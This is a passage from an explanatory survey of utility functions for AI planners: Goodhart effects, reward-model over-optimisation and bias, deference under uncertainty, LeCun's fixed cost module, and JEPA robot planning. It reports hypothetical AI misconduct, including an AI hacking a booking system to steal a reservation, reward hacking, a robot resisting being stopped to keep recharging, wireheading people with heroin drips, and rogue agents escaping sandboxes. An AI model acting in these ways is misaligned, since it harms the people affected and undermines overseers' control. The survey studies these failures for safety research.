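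The theorem applies to written goals as well as learned ones. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment, but a real planner with a faulty world model might simply fail, so Millidge may be right about agents of limited ability. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) likewise expects the big risks to come when AI systems can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training.

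### Why the planner works against the score

A learned utility model is most accurate near its training examples. Suppose its errors on other plans average to zero. The planner will still tend to choose overrated plans, because it picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the planner examines, the more overrated ones it finds. It therefore exploits the model's errors as an adversary would, although nobody designed it to.

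Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured a similar effect. In one task, a simulated agent had to go through a door in a wall to reach a place shown in a picture. The planner proposed 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, proposed more like them, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

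Only seven of the 13 combinations of task, world model and planner lost a large share of the problems they had solved, between 14% and 68%. The other six lost at most 8%.

The scoring rule in these tests was fixed and the errors were in the learned world model, so writing the utility function by hand would not prevent this failure. Learning it gives the planner a second set of errors to exploit. To address the world model's errors, Tian and colleagues added a small network that infers from the predicted states which actions the agent must have taken, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised the success rate to 76%. It is harder to think of a similar check for a score, because nothing else in the plan indicates how good the outcome should be.

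### How much a high score is worth

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people or machines start to aim for it. How much less reliable it becomes depends on the kind of error in the measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every plan's score does no harm, because the best plan still ranks first.

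Now let the error vary. Write the score of a plan as

U = V + E

where V is the plan's true value and E is the error. Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0. Among plans with score u, the average true value is then

u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If the value and the error have equal variance, a plan with U = 4 has an expected V of 4 × 1/2 = 2. We can't tell from the total how much came from value and how much from error, but on average each contributes half. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the expected V is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

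When both variances are 1, about one plan in 430 scores 4 or more. The expected V of such a plan is half its score, which is still much better than the average plan's V of 0. Searching longer keeps improving the result, since a plan that scores 8 has an expected V of 4.

That changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. If V is distributed as before and E exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x², the largest error among 10,000 plans will typically be around 100, while the best V will be only about 4. The top-scoring plan is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its V is on average close to 0. Past a certain point, expected V falls as the score rises. It is about 0.3 for a plan that scores 10 and about 0.03 for one that scores 100.

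*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that expected true value grows without limit as the score rises if true value has no upper limit and the error in the score is independent of true value and has a light enough tail. If the error is heavy-tailed, the score can rise without any gain in true value, even under a standard safeguard that penalises an AI for departing from its original behaviour.

Errors in a real utility model probably depend on true value. For example, a drug that hides John Smith's fever makes the score too high only if he is ill. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and constructs a case in which true value is never negative, but expected true value falls towards 0 as the score rises. In that case, hard optimisation selects plans close to the worst available and does worse than choosing at random.

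### Reward models under pressure

The most widely used learned utility models are reward models, which score language models' answers. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write many answers and keep the best-scoring one. The second method, best-of-N, is a simple form of planning.

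People can reward the wrong thing. Dragan imagines asking an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and puts her name on someone else's reservation. She sees that she has a table and gives the AI a thumbs up.

Nobody can measure the true value of an answer exactly, so experimenters usually use a larger or stronger model's score as a substitute. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this method to show that, as a language model optimises a reward model's score, the substitute score rises at first and then falls.

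Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with written criteria. Each training question came with a list of criteria, such as "well-organized", and a cheap language model judged which ones an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the researchers gave the model being trained medical questions from a different collection, and both the training judge and a stronger judge graded its answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

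The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the other judge's score rises. A list of criteria is about as readable as a goal can be, but it did not prevent the decline, because a network still determined what counted as meeting each criterion. When Yang and colleagues ignored about half of the criteria at each step, chosen at random, the fall on science questions shrank to 16.4 points.

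### Correcting the score with data

These results cast doubt on Millidge's hope that people can correct a learned function with data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much the amount of data matters. They treated the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model as the true ones and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then had the reward models choose the best of N answers, for many values of N, on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each.

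The largest true gain closely followed the pattern predicted by their theory, in which the gain can be no more than roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

Here σ is the spread of true values, M is the number of comparisons, and K measures how far the optimisation moves the AI from its original behaviour. The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6, which raises the limit by only 40%.

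Corrections may also wear off. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a reward model that gave only a number. Each update brought the reward model back into line with an expert model, but within 200 training steps the language model was over-optimising the new version. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), similarly reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows the problem but brings smaller gains each time. Correction with data works, but somebody has to keep doing it and notice when the score has gone wrong.

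The generalisation Millidge describes also has a drawback. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings along with its broad understanding of the world. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the difference, and a gap between these models and a third family, Qwen, remained even after 100,000. The people who supplied the comparisons had not chosen any of these differences.

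### Testing a score that nobody can read

When the utility function is learned, a reviewer can't look up the weight it gives to health, for example, and dispute it. But people can still test the function on invented futures, as they could with a written one, because it is separate from the planner.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) There were about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Reward models trained for similar purposes disagreed widely, and some gave very low scores to the names of groups such as Black people and Jews, possibly as a side effect of training them to avoid harmful text. This would be much harder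 to find in a finished chatbot, which might never produce those answers. But exhaustive testing is possible only for very short answers.

For longer answers, researchers test for particular faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models. An older one gave higher scores to long-winded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Fein and colleagues reduced these biases by finding the matching direction in the network's internal activity and removing it. The method did not work well on sycophancy, the tendency to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

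Other tools help reviewers find faults they had not thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible reasons for a reward model's scores and tests them by altering the answers. Using 50 pairs of answers, the method found six preferences that a language model could probably exploit, including one for prestigious-sounding language. Retraining against these preferences made three reward models harder to exploit without much loss of general ability. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that methods for editing a reward model directly can usually correct only a bias specified in advance.

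People can also compare two versions of a learned function on the same outcomes, or freeze one that has passed its tests. But freezing gives up the correction that Millidge valued, and if the world model keeps learning, the frozen function's inputs may change in meaning. Updating the function instead makes the earlier test results out of date.

An AI can be tested without anyone reading its network. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose training an AI on some of a large collection of specific requirements, then testing it on others. For a driverless car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs, and another to avoid rare hazards. Each has its own test cases and its own threshold for success. They measure how much worse the system does on requirements in general than on those it trained on, using the square of the amount by which it misses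 each threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 new test cases, regardless of how the system works internally.

The guarantee is about an average over the collection, but a planner searches for exceptions. Testers would therefore have to freeze the planner and the utility model, then test them together. They would also need a collection that represents what people want, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave as an open problem. A written utility function also differs from what its writers wanted, but a reader has some chance of spotting the difference without running 70,000 tests.

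### Uncertainty about the utility function

Designers could also let the agent admit that its utility function may be wrong. Dewey's value learner does this with its pool of possible functions. It scores a possible history h by averaging over them, with each function U weighted by its probability:

Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

Suppose the nurses' labels fit two functions equally well: "John has no infection" and "John looks well to the nurses". One drug cures him, and makes him look well, 90% of the time. Another always hides his symptoms and never cures him. An agent certain of the second function would choose the symptom-hiding drug, which scores 1 while the cure scores 0.9. An agent that gives each function a probability of 0.5 scores the symptom-hiding drug 0.5 and the cure 0.9, so it chooses the cure.

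This helps because a plan that exploits an error in one function usually scores badly on the others. But the right function has to be among the candidates and have enough weight. If the agent gave the second function a probability of 0.95, it would go back to hiding the symptoms.

An agent that is still learning its values might also try to influence what it learns, for example by steering people towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) concludes that this problem is fully solvable for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but warns that the restriction may be too tight for agents in general.

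Millidge suggests a related safeguard. If the utility model also estimated its own uncertainty, the estimate would be very high for plans far from its training data, and the agent would have no strong preference among them. This requires the model to detect when a plan is unlike its training data. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the final states predicted for failing plans usually looked as familiar as real ones, because the planner had searched for futures that looked like success. Measures of unfamiliarity did little better than chance at identifying the bad plans. Those errors were in a world model, but a planner could exploit errors in a utility model in the same way.

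Russell's off-switch game is an example of what he calls an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a utility function that only the person knows. The robot in that game assigned its plan a 0.6 chance of being good, and it gained 4 by letting the person decide. If it watches the person for longer and becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and waiting is worth 9.9. The robot will then act without asking if waiting lowers utility by more than 0.1, perhaps because the plan is urgent.

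A robot that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes their dispute with Russell's group about it. A commenter in *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but does not find the objection compelling. If the robot has learned correctly, it has little need to ask.

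The danger is that the robot becomes 99% sure of the wrong utility function, which could happen if it misreads the person's behaviour. It might also dismiss the person's objections as irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain and considers the person irrational. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that the robot is uncertain only about which utility function people have, never about whether they have one. If people's preferences are incomplete, there may be no such function to discover.

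Every utility function in the pool also has to take its inputs from the world model. If they all depend only on John Smith's medical record, more evidence may change how much weight the robot gives each one, but it will never lead the robot to care about his body.

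## How do explicit cost functions work in today's learned world models?

Yann LeCun wants AI systems to learn their world model but keep a fixed goal that people have designed. He writes the goal as a cost, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the planner tries to minimize it. Researchers have built robots that plan roughly this way. The robots' costs are much simpler than the one LeCun proposes, but tests show how heavily a cost depends on the learned model that supplies its input.

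### LeCun's fixed cost module

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes everything specific in that paper about the agent's goal. One part of the agent estimates the current state of the world from its sensors, and a world model predicts the states that different actions would lead to. An "intrinsic cost" module gives each state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the agent tries to keep this number low over the long run.

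A robot's discomfort might rise when its battery runs down, it gets too close to a fire or it picks up a dangerous tool. It might fall when the robot meets something new, people praise it or it sees joy in people nearby. Engineers would hard-wire these terms into the cost module. LeCun wants the module to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)" to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

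This protects the goal but gives up one advantage of writing it down. Operators are external modifiers too, so if they found a mistake in the module, they would presumably have to retire the agent and build a corrected version.

The fixed module also can't guide the agent alone, because the planner plans only a limited number of steps ahead. LeCun therefore adds a trainable "critic" that estimates future discomfort, much as AlphaGo's network estimated who would win from an unfinished position. The agent's choices then depend on both the fixed module and a trained network, which weakens the claim that it can pursue only the goal its designers gave it.

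### LeCun and Bengio on whether AI should have goals

LeCun made that claim most strongly in February 2026, in a post arguing with Yoshua Bengio, who had spoken at a summit in Delhi. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the post. According to LeCun, Bengio thinks AI systems should be like idealised scientists, making predictions without having any goal, because goals would give them drives and desires.

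LeCun answers that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that large language models are unsafe, but thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He would design AI systems so that "they can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", and include safety guardrails among those goals.

Bengio's and LeCun's positions are closer than they sound. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes Bengio's complaint that today's AIs have "goals that we did not put in", and LeCun's architecture is meant to exclude such goals. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he is now very confident people can build AI without hidden goals, through an approach he calls "Scientist AI". LeCun describes this as roughly a world model without a cost or a planner. Someone who asks it what ten plans would lead to, and then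 carries out the best one, does the planning and supplies the cost themselves. That keeps a person in every decision, which is safer but slow. LeCun's agent can act alone, but its cost function limits how well it acts. According to The Decoder, LeCun accepts that the morality of machines will depend on how people define the machines' goals and guardrails.

LeCun can now try this at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). LeCun (2024) also used the name in slides for systems that learn world models from their senses, have lasting memory and plan actions to fulfil an objective. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*).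 Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left to build world models and regards large language models as a dead end.

Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that in October 2026 LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. A leak explains how an agent reached the outside world but not why it did harm there, and a better goal should prevent that harm. Park (2026), for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that later that month LeCun described AI development with proper safety standards as safer than building jets. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his view in February that such models are intrinsically unsafe.

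### What code belongs in the cost module?

Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to very capable AI, and even to kind AI. His objection is that nobody has worked out what code to put in the cost module. LeCun's paper spends only a few words on each of the terms that would make the agent kind, so Byrnes tries to turn them into a program:

1. A robot records video of whatever it happens to be doing.
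2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain.
3. A weighted average turns the five ratings into one score, with pain counting against.
4. Engineers train a network to predict this score for any frame, freeze it and install it in the cost module.

Suppose the robot straps people into beds and puts them on heroin drips, and they keep thanking it in their delirium. It may get full marks on every question, because the people around it are joyful, praise it and feel no pain. Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily do this, but he sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

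The network could also give high scores to things that aren't people. The robot might find that films of happy people lower its discomfort, and start making its own. While editing one, it might discover that distorting the picture's texture in a certain way lowers its discomfort far more, because the distortion triggers an error in the frozen network. Freezing the network prevents the robot from changing it, but the robot can still search for inputs that the network scores wrongly.

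The critic adds its own errors because it has learned from situations the agent has met, and an agent that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike any of them. Byrnes thinks penalizing unfamiliar plans is promising, but the obvious ways of doing so would severely limit the agent's ability to learn and do research.

He also objects to the cost terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it from recharging, which is a case of instrumental convergence. Designers could remove hunger and pain, but curiosity may be essential to learning a good world model. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also create similar incentives.

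Byrnes thinks researchers should settle whether the AI will care about people before they continue with the rest of LeCun's proposal, even if every part of the paper is a sketch. He compares the paper to a plan to breed a new intelligent species that leaves that question for later. He admits that a solution probably exists, since kind people do. He guesses that the human equivalent of the cost module would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows how to write them.

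A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that in LeCun's design the cost module reads the world model's latent variables, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help with doctored films, but thought it would make the labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on which of these the AI's internal state represents at that moment, and the person labelling can't easily tell which. He also asked how a fixed module could read latent variables that change as the agent learns.

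Another commenter answered that developers could update the world model's high-level concepts as rarely as the cost module, perhaps every five years, and check both each time. Separate networks could translate the model's states into text for people to read. This plan might prevent the ontological crises that come with a changing model, but an agent that can't form new high-level concepts for five years would be bad at science.

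A third commenter suggested that the AI should aim for whatever people today would approve of if they were properly informed and not manipulated. This would rule out the heroin drips, but the commenter admitted that an AI might fully understand the idea and it could still be hard to make that idea the AI's goal, which is the pointers problem. Byrnes replied that it is easy to improve on LeCun's sketch, but that nobody has a proposal good enough to give strong reason to believe the AI won't want to kill people. Someone else observed that an agent that cannot alter its cost module can still arrange not to find out about the harm it causes, as people do when they tell their staff not to report certain things.

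LeCun and Byrnes mostly address different steps. LeCun argues that a planner will follow the cost that engineers install, while Byrnes argues that the engineers have no good cost to install. Byrnes admits that the classifier he invented may not be what LeCun had in mind, but any other way to detect "joy in nearby humans" would still have to find joy in a learned model.

### Distance from a goal picture

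Existing robots avoid that difficulty by using a cost function that contains no concepts. LeCun favours a type of world model called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a representation of the next image, which is a long list of numbers that a trained encoder computes, instead of predicting every pixel. The model can then ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. To give a robot with this kind of model a goal, someone shows it a picture of the finished task.

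The best-known example is in Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), *V-JEPA 2*, on which LeCun is also an author. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it fill in hidden parts, then froze it. A second network learned how a robot arm's movements change the representation, using less than 62 hours of robot video without labels or rewards. The robot then chooses each movement as follows:

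1. The encoder converts the current camera image into about 360,000 numbers, and does the same for the goal picture.
2. The planner proposes 800 small movements of the arm.
3. For each movement, the world model predicts the numbers that the next camera image will produce.
4. The cost of a movement is the total difference between its predicted numbers and those of the goal.
5. The planner proposes new movements similar to the cheapest ones, and repeats this ten times.
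6. The robot makes the movement it has settled on, takes a new picture and starts again.

In symbols, the cost of an action a is

E(a) = Σ |predicted(a) − goal|

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the representation. Suppose there were only three, and the goal picture gave 2, 0 and 5. A movement that should produce 1, 0 and 4 costs 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and one that should produce 2, 3 and 5 costs 3, so the robot makes the first movement. But if the second number tracked the sunlight on the table, and the other two tracked a cup, the second movement would have been better. Nobody has written down what any of the numbers mean.

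Assran and colleagues tested the method on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The arms always reached a target position. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and they moved the cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. A rival system trained to imitate human operators grasped the cup in 15% of attempts and never grasped the box, and it moved the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. So this simple cost works fairly well on new objects in new rooms, even though nobody designed it for any particular task.

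The robot also needed help. To move an object, it needed two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and it switched between them on a fixed schedule. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to the side, but the cost was lowest at about 5. The robot can correct such errors because it takes a new picture after every movement, but an irreversible action would leave no chance to correct them.

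The formula is easy to read, but the goal it expresses depends on the picture and the encoder. A picture of a healthy John Smith would also include his clothes and furniture, and would leave out everything beyond the frame. The V-JEPA 2 robot encodes each image separately, so a good enough print of the goal picture, placed in front of the lens, would count as reaching the goal. The robot doesn't do this because it chooses only among small arm movements.

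### Does a shorter distance mean more progress?

A planner that minimises this distance will succeed only if the plans that the model predicts will end closer to the goal really do. In August 2026, Wang, Zuo and colleagues measured how often this holds for LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model that LeCun helped to develop (*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*). In their main test, a simulated agent has to push a block into position. For each of 30 pairs of starting points and goals, they ranked 64 random plans both by the model's predicted distance from the goal and by the distance that remained after the simulator ran the plan.

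They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.28, and in six of the 30 cases the correlation was zero or negative. In a separate test, it fell as the planner narrowed its search, from 0.40 among the initial random plans to 0.23 halfway through. Among the best 30 plans at the end it was 0.04, so the cost gave the planner almost no information about which of them was best.

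Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between m and L, and the world model's prediction is off by at most e. A plan that really ends a distance c from the goal then has a cost between m × c − e and L × c + e. If m is 1, L is 2 and e is 0.5, a plan that ends 3 units from the goal could cost as much as 6.5. The planner is certain to prefer it only to plans that end more than 7 units away, since those must cost more than 6.5. Gaps that large are common among random plans but rare among the best ones.

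The same formula can also become useless when the encoder changes. LeWorldModel's training includes a term that keeps the representations spread out. Without it, the encoder gives nearly the same numbers for every image, and the highest cost among random plans is only about 0.5% above the lowest. Success at pushing the block falls from 49% to 2%, but a reviewer who read only the written cost could not tell the two systems apart.

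To improve the ranking, Wang and colleagues trained the model on two extra tasks: inferring the agent's action from two consecutive representations, and predicting a demonstrator's next action from the current representation and the goal. They left the planner and its cost function unchanged. After one pass through the training data, the rank correlation had risen from 0.28 to 0.41, and the success rate from 49% to 93%. With more training, the gap in success rates narrowed, with the new model at 98.7% and the original at a published 96%.

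The better ranking can't explain all of that improvement. The first exercise alone raised the correlation to 0.42, but success only to 64%. Even with both exercises, the correlation among the best plans stayed close to zero, so the planner couldn't tell excellent plans from good ones. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, on short simulated tasks, so chance may account for some of the differences.

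They also tested how much information the representations contained. Simple probes could recover the state of the world and the agent's actions about equally well from all the working versions, although those versions' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. This matters for tying a goal to a learned model, because a concept can be present in the representation and still have little influence on a cost that measures overall distance.

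### Tying the representation to measurements

Another way to improve the distance is to train the model to track quantities that people can name. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, trained a model to recover the measured physical state, such as positions and speeds, from two consecutive representations. The model also had to recover the action, as in the first exercise above. The measurements are needed only during training, and afterwards the robot plans with images and the usual distance.

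Both teams used the same four simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on each task. The two rows for Liu and colleagues are averages over three separately trained models.

| Model | Moving between rooms | Reaching | Pushing a block | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
| Wang and colleagues, both exercises | 96 | 87.3 | 98.7 | 80.7 |
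| Liu and colleagues, actions only | 94 | 63 | 83 | 85 |
| Liu and colleagues, actions and measurements | 100 | 85 | 98 | 87 |

Adding the measurements helped on all four tasks, most of all on reaching. It is also a modest step towards solving the binding problem, because it pushes the model to represent quantities that its designers chose. But the simulator gave Liu and colleagues a complete and correct list of the relevant quantities, and it reported values they could train on, such as the position of a cube. There is no comparable instrument for measuring whether a person is flourishing.

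### Dangers the camera can't see

LeCun's guardrails would need the world model to represent whatever they forbid. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a case where it might not. A robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety system had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The system learned to detect danger from the world model's latent state. It lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed in 17 of 20 with only the ordinary camera.

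An ordinary image contains little information about temperature. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy estimated that such an image removed about 22% of the uncertainty over whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for an infrared image. A simple classifier that used the ordinary images was still right 87% of the time, mainly because the wax was usually safe. Its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe moments counted equally. Designers who checked only the 87% figure might have trusted the classifier.

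In a classic control system, an engineer lists temperature as a variable, so the system can at least represent its uncertainty about it. A learned model may have no such variable. To address this, the researchers trained a model that takes only ordinary images as input but must also predict infrared ones. Its safety system then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it still couldn't detect when the wax was getting too hot and often acted much too early. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan makes things safer, but not how to infer the temperature.

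In a second test, the robot had to tilt an opaque bottle, which might be empty or full of rice, without spilling. The ordinary camera could detect a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. A model with a touch sensor in the robot's finger made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

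Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy then used these 50 spills to set a stricter threshold for each model. The camera-only robot could go ahead only if the predicted chance of a spill was below 2%, while the robot with touch could go up to 24%. Both then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. But when the bottle was empty, so pouring was harmless, the robot with touch completed the movement 60% of the time and the camera-only robot only 18%. A stricter threshold can make up for a missing variable, but it makes the robot refuse a lot of safe work. This approach also requires designers to know that something is missing, and here they knew only because they had set up the test around it.

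### Constraints in metres and degrees

Of these systems, the parking robot in *JEPA-Shield* comes closest to having an explicit utility function in the full sense. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) wrote its goal and guardrails in ordinary physical terms, and trained separate networks to translate the world model's predictions into those terms. The robot must reach a given position and heading without hitting anything, leaving the area or, if it has a trailer, jackknifing.

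The world model is LeWorldModel, frozen after training on overhead images. One extra network converts its predicted futures into positions and angles, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. Both networks can make errors, so the researchers compared predictions with reality on 1,000 held-out trips and set the error margin so that about 95% of trips stayed within it throughout. The planner treats the vehicle as if it could be anywhere inside that margin. It also checks that the vehicle could brake safely after each step of a plan, and cuts the plan short where it couldn't.

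The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in 96 parking problems of each kind. The last column is for a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park.

| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a goal picture | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for low predicted clearance | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| Physical cost, no safety checks | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
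| Safety checks without error margins | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
| Full system | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

In a separate test, the goal-picture planner succeeded at least 97% of the time when the goal was about a metre away, about a third of the time at 2.4 metres, and between 0 and 21% of the time at 4 metres. Every parking problem starts at least 6.8 metres from the goal. The planners in the first and third rows differ in more than their cost functions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the cost function, but the planner given a goal in physical terms clearly handles longer manoeuvres.

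The full system broke no safety rule in 288 attempts, although a true failure rate of about 1% could also produce that result. Without the checks, the tractor and trailer broke a rule in 34% of attempts. The planner that penalised low predicted clearance also had a learned estimate of danger, yet it broke the rules in 42% of its attempts with the trailer. Progress towards the goal can outweigh a penalty, and the planner can exploit errors in the estimate.

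Kim, Yuceel and colleagues also prove that a plan will keep to the rules with 95% probability, under assumptions that the real system only partly meets. The proof assumes that the vehicle carries out a whole plan, but their vehicle replans every fifth of a second. It also assumes that the map of unsafe areas is reliable, that obstacles don't move, and that the chosen plan resembles the 1,000 test trips, which followed recorded drivers and controllers. But a planner that searches through hundreds of candidate plans may favour those whose errors are unusually large.

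The translation into physical terms worked because a simulator had labelled the vehicle's position and the unsafe areas in more than 12,000 training episodes for each setting. Jackknifing is also easy to define because it depends on the angle between the tractor and its trailer. To write a cost function for John Smith's health in the same way, engineers would need thousands of examples with labels as reliable as the simulator's, including cases where he looks well but is ill.

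## Do language models that understand written instructions remove the problem?

A language model trained on medical textbooks, novels and conversations can recognize that a man is still ill if a drug has only hidden his fever. Designers may therefore not need thousands of labelled cases to specify what "healthy" means. Perhaps they could write the goal in English and use the model to determine what the words refer to.

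### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023) makes the best-known case for this kind of optimism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. (He is not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen.) He separates the task of producing a function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of getting an AI to care about those evaluations. He argues that researchers at MIRI used to expect both tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to accomplishing the first.

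Barnett cites an essay by Yudkowsky as evidence of what MIRI expected. In it, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant that wish by throwing her out of the building, because the wish leaves out her health and much else. Barnett also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares retold a scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail like the broom, because they usually follow what people mean.

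His argument needs more than a model that understands human values. An AI could understand them perfectly and still lie or stay silent, and then nobody could make use of its knowledge. But GPT-4 answers when people ask it which outcomes are good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. A program could therefore send it a description of an outcome o and use the reply as the utility:

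U(o) = the language model's answer to "How good is o?"

Nobody would have to list human values or search a network for them. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about these values, or that alignment as a whole is easy. In a simpler restatement a year later, he said that people who wrote about AI safety around 2015 often imagined an AI rigidly following a goal programmed in a language such as Python, with disastrous results. He said the language models that companies later built mostly do what their users intend.

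The two sides also disagree about what MIRI used to say, and both quote Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. Barnett cites its remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares cites its warning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. An early version of the paper warns that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which supports Barnett's reading that MIRI worried about both tasks.

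### Understanding a goal and having it

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part is making the AI prefer what people would approve of, and the complexity of human values matters because it makes them a small target for whatever process instils the AI's preferences. He compared progress on getting AI to understand human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts but don't solve the main problem. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered an explicit human value function an important part of the alignment problem.

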